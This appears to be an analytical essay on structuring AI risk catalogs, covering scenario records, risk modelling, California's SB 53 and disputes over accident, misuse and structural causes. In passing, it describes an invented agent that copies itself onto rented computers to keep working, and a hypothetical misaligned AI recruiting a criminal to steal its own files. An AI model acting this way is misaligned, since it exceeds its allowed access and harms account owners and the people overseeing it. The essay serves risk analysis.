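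Assessors can build such a chain forward from a capability, by asking what it could lead to, or backward from a harm, by asking what would have to happen first. OpenAI's list starts from capabilities and Meta's from outcomes. If both companies wrote out the full chain, a reader could see whether they had the same threat in mind.

### Adding numbers to the chain

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk from such chains. Like the EU's code, it treats capabilities as sources of risk, so a model's test results become evidence about particular steps in a chain.

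Barrett and colleagues have built models of this kind for cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the harm.

In the bank fraud example, a criminal with an AI agent could call 10,000 customers, for an expected loss of €50,000. If the same criminal could have called only 1,000 without AI, with the same success rate, the expected loss would have been €5,000, so the AI adds €45,000. This is the capability's contribution to one harm, and it can be measured without listing the capability as a separate risk.

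The estimate can be badly wrong if the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts give a new AI model a 50% chance of being able to do each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can do all five is only about 3%. If a single underlying skill decides all five, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, although the assumption is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as the chain grows, because there are 10 pairs to check among 5 quantities and 45 among 10.

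More detail can therefore make an estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Some workshop participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile with so little data. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several imperfect models, since the same safeguard may work best in all of them even when their estimates of expected damage differ.

### California joins conduct to a size of harm

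A legal definition can connect a cause to a harm without a full model of how one leads to the other. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk this way. In the text published by Counsel Stack, the first part of the definition requires a risk that a developer's work with an advanced model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

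According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the second part of the definition requires the harm to result from a single incident related to loss of control, autonomous crime or help with CBRN weapons. These three are as mixed as the labels in other lists, but the same minimum harm applies to all of them, so loss of control of a harmless model doesn't meet the definition.

A definition like this is easier to write than a complete set of scenarios, but it leaves out harms that arise in other ways. If a faulty AI system recommended lethal doses at several hospitals and 60 patients died, the number of deaths would be high enough, but the cause doesn't seem to fit any of the three kinds of conduct. The requirement of a single incident also excludes slow or scattered damage. If a thousand unconnected gangs each stole $2 million with the same model, the losses would total $2 billion,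 but no single incident would reach $1 billion.

### The four entries as scenario records

The list of autonomous replication, fraud, misuse and opacity can be rewritten as *scenario records*, each describing one chain with the same fields. The table below has four invented records, two of which reuse earlier cases: the student who asks a chatbot about a medical dosage against the supplier's instructions, and the hospital patient who dies because of a mislabelled training record.

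| Field | Bank fraud | Self-copying agent | Student's overdose | Hospital death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Criminal | The AI agent | Student | Doctor |
| Cause | Misuse, in order to steal | The agent copies itself to keep working on a task | Misuse, with no intent to harm | Mislabelled training data |
| Capability | Imitating a voice and holding a conversation | Self-replication | Answering medical questions fluently | Recommending doses |
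| Affordance | Phone line and customers' numbers | Internet access and a password for rented computers | Direct access for the public | Access to patients' records |
| Conditions | The bank doesn't call back; the developer can't explain why the model complied | Nobody checks the account; the operator can't explain what the agent is doing | The student can't see how the chatbot chose the dose | Nobody checks the dose |
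| Harm | Lost savings | Large computing bills | Poisoning | Death |
| Affected party | Bank's customers | Owner of the account | Student | Patient |

The old entries now belong in different fields. Misuse is a cause in two of the records. Fraud has been divided into the criminal's act and the customers' loss. Self-replication is a capability, and whoever wrote its record had to decide who would suffer if a model used it. The hospital death, which fitted none of the four original entries, has a record of its own.

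Three of the four records now list opacity as a condition, and in each it makes the harm more likely or harder to stop. The fourth omits it because the hospital's engineers traced the mistake within a day. A regulator could search the conditions field for opacity and find every chain in which it matters, which would be more informative than a single entry called "opacity".

A record can list opacity under conditions even when it seems to harm someone directly. For example, when a bank refuses someone a loan and can't explain why, the applicant loses the chance to challenge the decision, and the record can list that loss under harm.

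The seven fields don't include a propensity, such as the model's willingness to help the criminal. An editor could put it in the conditions field, but a developer that tests propensities separately would probably want an eighth field.

### What complete records cost

Scenario records can multiply quickly. The bank fraud could be carried out by phone or video call, target customers or staff, and involve an outsider or a corrupt employee. These three choices alone produce eight records, and counting them would be as misleading as counting the entries in a mixed list.

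An author also can't fill in a harm that nobody has foreseen. Chin takes the pathway for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction, explaining that people who worry about this danger usually argue that catastrophe is the default outcome once superintelligence exists, without specifying the physical steps. A catalog that required a complete chain would have to omit the danger or invent details. Allowing "unknown" in the harm field would be better, because it would keep the capability on the list and make the gap visible.

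Even a long list of complete chains will cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards against the same attack, but it is weak support for a claim that a model is safe.

A bank could check its fraud estimates against next year's losses, but researchers have no such data for catastrophes that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues consider validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Researchers can still check some steps separately, or test whether the result changes much when they vary a doubtful number.

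Records from different developers are comparable only if the developers divide their chains into similar steps. In cybersecurity, MITRE's ATT&CK framework provides a shared vocabulary for an attacker's steps, but Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for CBRN threats, manipulation or loss of control. Two developers could describe the same danger in those areas with different steps, and a reader would have trouble matching their records.

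The most useful details may be the most dangerous to publish, and Meta already withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. A company could publish all seven fields in general terms and show the detailed steps only to a regulator or an independent evaluator. The public could then check whether two companies were worried about the same actor and the same harm, but only those with access could tell whether the companies expected the attack to work the same way.

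## Does a useful list need a single unit?

Separating the units takes work that some purposes may not justify. Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate taxonomies for harms and risk sources, but only as an example. They conclude that there is "no obvious best way" to arrange a long list of risk sources, and they think completeness matters more than arrangement.

For a checklist, this is a strong argument, because repeating a danger does much less harm than omitting one. Suppose a mixed list has 40 redundant entries and a safety engineer spends five minutes on each. The repetition wastes a little over three hours. If an editor tidied the list and accidentally removed a danger with a 1% chance of causing a €1 million loss, the omission would cost €10,000 on average.

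Overlap can even help, because different words remind people of different things. Suppose any of three entries could remind an engineer of the voice-cloning fraud against the bank, and the engineer has a 30% chance of missing it under each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it under all three is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. They probably aren't independent, since an engineer who doesn't know how banks approve transfers could miss the fraud under every heading, but the chance is still lower than the 30% for a single entry.

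### Knowing whether a list is complete

The weak point of the argument is that a disorganised list is hard to check for gaps. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that their catalog isn't exhaustive and offer it as a starting point.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) makes its taxonomy complete by organising it like a fault tree. In fault tree analysis, safety engineers start from a failure and divide the ways it could happen until every possibility has a branch. *TASRA* starts from harm to a whole society and divides it using up to five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators: whether they are a unified group, whether they expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm, whether they intended it, and whether they act mainly for a state. The answers place every such harm in one of six types.

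Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can cover every case without being useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all but teach nobody anything.

The tree has a place for every harm, even disasters nobody has imagined, but it doesn't name each one. An engineer who reads "worse than expected" won't learn what to look for, and a long catalog of specific dangers is better for teaching that. An editor could use the tree to find branches with few entries, then ask specialists to fill them.

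A list with mixed units can work well for searching, because a developer can look up "voice cloning", a bank can look up "fraud", and both will find something relevant. Mixed units cause errors when people count, rank or compare the entries.

People often use a list in ways its authors didn't mainly intend. Slattery and colleagues recommend the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, but they also suggest that organisations demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. An auditor who receives that documentation may well count the subdomains. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the same 24 and published a ranking, although they warn readers to be careful with direct comparisons. Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalog in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it, and they can't control what those writers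 do with it.

The completeness argument is therefore a good reason to keep entries of every unit, but not to leave the units unmarked, because an editor can add a column giving each entry's unit without deleting anything.

### Harms that nobody can describe yet

Another argument for mixed lists is that people may be able to name only a capability or a property for some dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime.

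A harm can be far removed from the technology that contributes to it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes one interpretation of the First World War, in which Europe's railways helped cause the outbreak because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate this interpretation. If it is right, someone listing the dangers of railways in 1900 could easily have included derailments but would probably have missed a world war. They could still have listed the interlocking schedules, which were a property of the system.

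Not knowing what harm will result is a good reason to include capabilities and properties. But a scenario record can already hold them with "unknown" in the harm field, so there is no need for a mixed list without labels.

Authors also rarely know nothing about the harm a capability could cause. Risk lists leave out AI models' ability to translate poetry, presumably because their authors can't think of a serious harm it would cause. An author who includes self-replication must have some harm in mind, such as a model taking over other people's computers. Readers would understand why the entry is there if the author described that harm, even vaguely.

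### One false statement, three units

A deeper objection is that the borders between units are unclear. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of falsehoods, which they could count as either a capability or an inadequacy. Among other catalogs, Bengio and colleagues treat false statements as a limitation, while the AI Risk Repository includes deception among dangerous capabilities.

The competency question in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (did the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful?) suggests a way to tell them apart. The answer depends on what the user asked for, as when a model writes a realistic summary of a court case that never took place.

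| What the user asked for | Why the model wrote the summary | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A court case for a novel | It can write convincing fiction | Capability |
| A real precedent | It didn't know of one and filled the gap | Property (unreliability) |
| A real precedent | It knew of one but gave a false one anyway | Propensity |

The entry "generates falsehoods" is unclear partly because it leaves out what the user asked for. A coder who knows that the user wanted a novel can easily code the first row.

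The other two rows are harder to tell apart, because the coder has to find out what the model knew. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish mistakes, where an AI system doesn't realise that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. They admit that this relies on a "very expansive" notion of knowing. A news report about a lawyer who cited a false case would seldom contain enough information to decide. The second row is also debatable, since filling a gap instead of admitting ignorance is a tendency as well as a weakness.

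### Accident, misuse and structure

The longest dispute about borders is over how to divide causes. Writers on AI risk often divide them into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both classes direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the engineer or criminal who took it. They add a *structural* perspective, which covers the incentives and environment that made the harm likely. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off.

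One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Regulation or legal liability might have removed that pressure, but better vision software wouldn't have.

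Many people then treated "structural" as a third class alongside accident and misuse. Sam Clarke, writing with Jess Whittlestone, objects in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash can be partly an accident and also have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk. Clarke later commented that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean if each risk were named after the cause it mostly has.

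David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, goes further and asks people to stop using the two classes as a pair without caveats, at least for existential risks (x-risks). He expects developers to release AI systems recklessly because they would accept some danger to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. He thinks "accident" would excuse them by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the result, and "misuse" would wrongly suggest that they wanted a disaster.

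Krueger also writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as an introduction. But Clarke and Whittlestone warn against this kind of proportion in that post. His claim would fit better with the post if he said that structural causes matter a great deal in most such risks.

Several people who replied to Krueger didn't hear "accident" as an excuse. John Wentworth associates the word with obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" suggests more strongly that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted some pair of terms to separate an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to, since newcomers often assume the second.

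Some definitions do support Krueger's reading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices". If a developer skips safety tests to meet a deadline and the system then harms someone, the case isn't an accident under that definition. It isn't misuse either, because nobody meant to cause harm. The term "misuse" has a similar problem. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) counts users who "unknowingly misuse" a system under unintentional harm, a category that would include the student who trusted a chatbot for a medical dosage.

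A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposes a finer scale from law. It has five levels: intent, a known side effect, a known risk of a side effect (recklessness), a risk that one should have known about (negligence), and an accident that nobody could have expected. The developer who skipped the tests would be reckless or negligent, depending on whether it knew of the risk. The scale fills the gap, but a coder would need evidence of what people knew, which may only come out in court.

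The scale covers intent but not structural causes, which are separate because an engineer can be reckless with or without pressure from competitors. A catalog could record both, so nobody would have to choose whether to class the Uber crash as accidental or structural.

The people in this dispute divide causes differently, but they can all agree that the crash killed someone, so none of this shows that causes and harms are inseparable.

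### Sorting by cause

Anyone who separates the units still has to choose which one to use for the main headings. The best argument for causes is that they help people choose safeguards. Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas for this reason:

- *Misuse*, where a user intends harm, calls for security, monitoring and restricted access.
- *Misalignment*, where the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, calls for better oversight in training and for controls that still work if training fails.
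- *Mistakes* call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages.
- *Structural risks* often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is for AI audits, separates attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A company can then give each group of risks to the people who know how to deal with it.

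Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are not a categorization, because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own files, and a developer would need safeguards from two areas. If a government built an AI weapon that worked as planned, that would be neither misuse nor misalignment, since nobody would be acting against the developer's intent. Critch and Russell's tree covers that case as "state weaponization".

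Whether a harm counts as structural also depends on the exact test. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls wouldn't have prevented it. Leaving the brake on would apparently have prevented the Uber crash, so the crash isn't structural by this test, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to illustrate the structural perspective. (Dafoe is an author of both works.) The two views are compatible if the test applies to a single crash and the structural perspective to the general level of risk, because engineers at another company could face the same pressure.

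### Sorting by harm

Causes are most useful to people who can act on them, such as developers. A bank can protect its customers by calling them back before large transfers, whether the fraud uses a cloned voice, a human impersonator or a forged letter. A list sorted by harm would group these three cases under lost savings instead of separating them by cause.

Sorting by harm also draws attention to the people affected, whom a list built only around what developers and criminals do could leave out. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

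Harms may also be easier to agree on. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it. They attribute disagreement about responsibility largely to values, such as how much blame belongs to someone early in the chain of events. Labels like "accident" and "misuse" bring some of the disagreement about responsibility into a list.

But a list of harms includes only the victims its compilers thought of. The harm scale in Saeri and colleagues' study had ten areas, and none directly covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts rating AI welfare to adapt the area on human and civil rights, which they found difficult. The researchers left that risk out of their figures and warned against taking its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

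The best order depends on the reader. A developer choosing safeguards will usually want causes first, while a regulator deciding whom to protect or compensate will want harms first. If a catalog records both for each entry, readers can sort it either way.

### Rules for borderline cases

A distinction with an unclear border can still be useful if coders have a rule for the unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues concede that "before deployment" and "after deployment" simplify a process in which developers keep retraining and updating their models. Suppose a company releases a model in March, retrains it in June on mislabelled data, and releases the new version in July, when it harms a patient. The mislabelling came after the March release but before the July one. If the rule is to count from the release of the version that caused the harm, every coder will choose "before deployment".

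Rob Bensinger suggested a rule of this kind in reply to Krueger. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI but loses control of it, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because what the person wanted no longer affects the outcome. The rule is clear and suits a researcher who studies how AI systems escape control, but a prosecutor would probably prefer a different one.

Some rules for sorting risks fail in the cases where they are most needed. Saeri and colleagues put a risk under weapons and cyberattacks if the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. But they acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

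A rule can also be easy to apply and still mislead. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks, assigns responsibility to the AI system when a failure is intrinsic to the design, and to the end user when harm results from intentional human action. Two coders could easily agree that a failure caused by bad design belongs in the first group, but the rule leaves out the people who designed the system.

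The label matters as well. Coders could follow a rule that "accident" means only that nobody intended the harm, but readers who haven't seen the rule may take the word as an excuse. Krueger thought "unintentional" would probably be a better term in most cases.

The remaining unclear cases matter if there are enough of them to change the conclusion. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI systems simplifies reality, because many risks come from interactions between the two. They attributed 42% of risks to AI and 38% to humans, and coded 21% as "Other" (the figures are rounded). Counting all the "Other" risks as human would put humans ahead by 59% to 42%, while counting them all as AI would put AI ahead by 63% to 38%. The Repository therefore can't show which of the two accounts for more of the listed risks. An editor can make the same check between any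 two categories by coding the unclear cases first one way and then the other, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.
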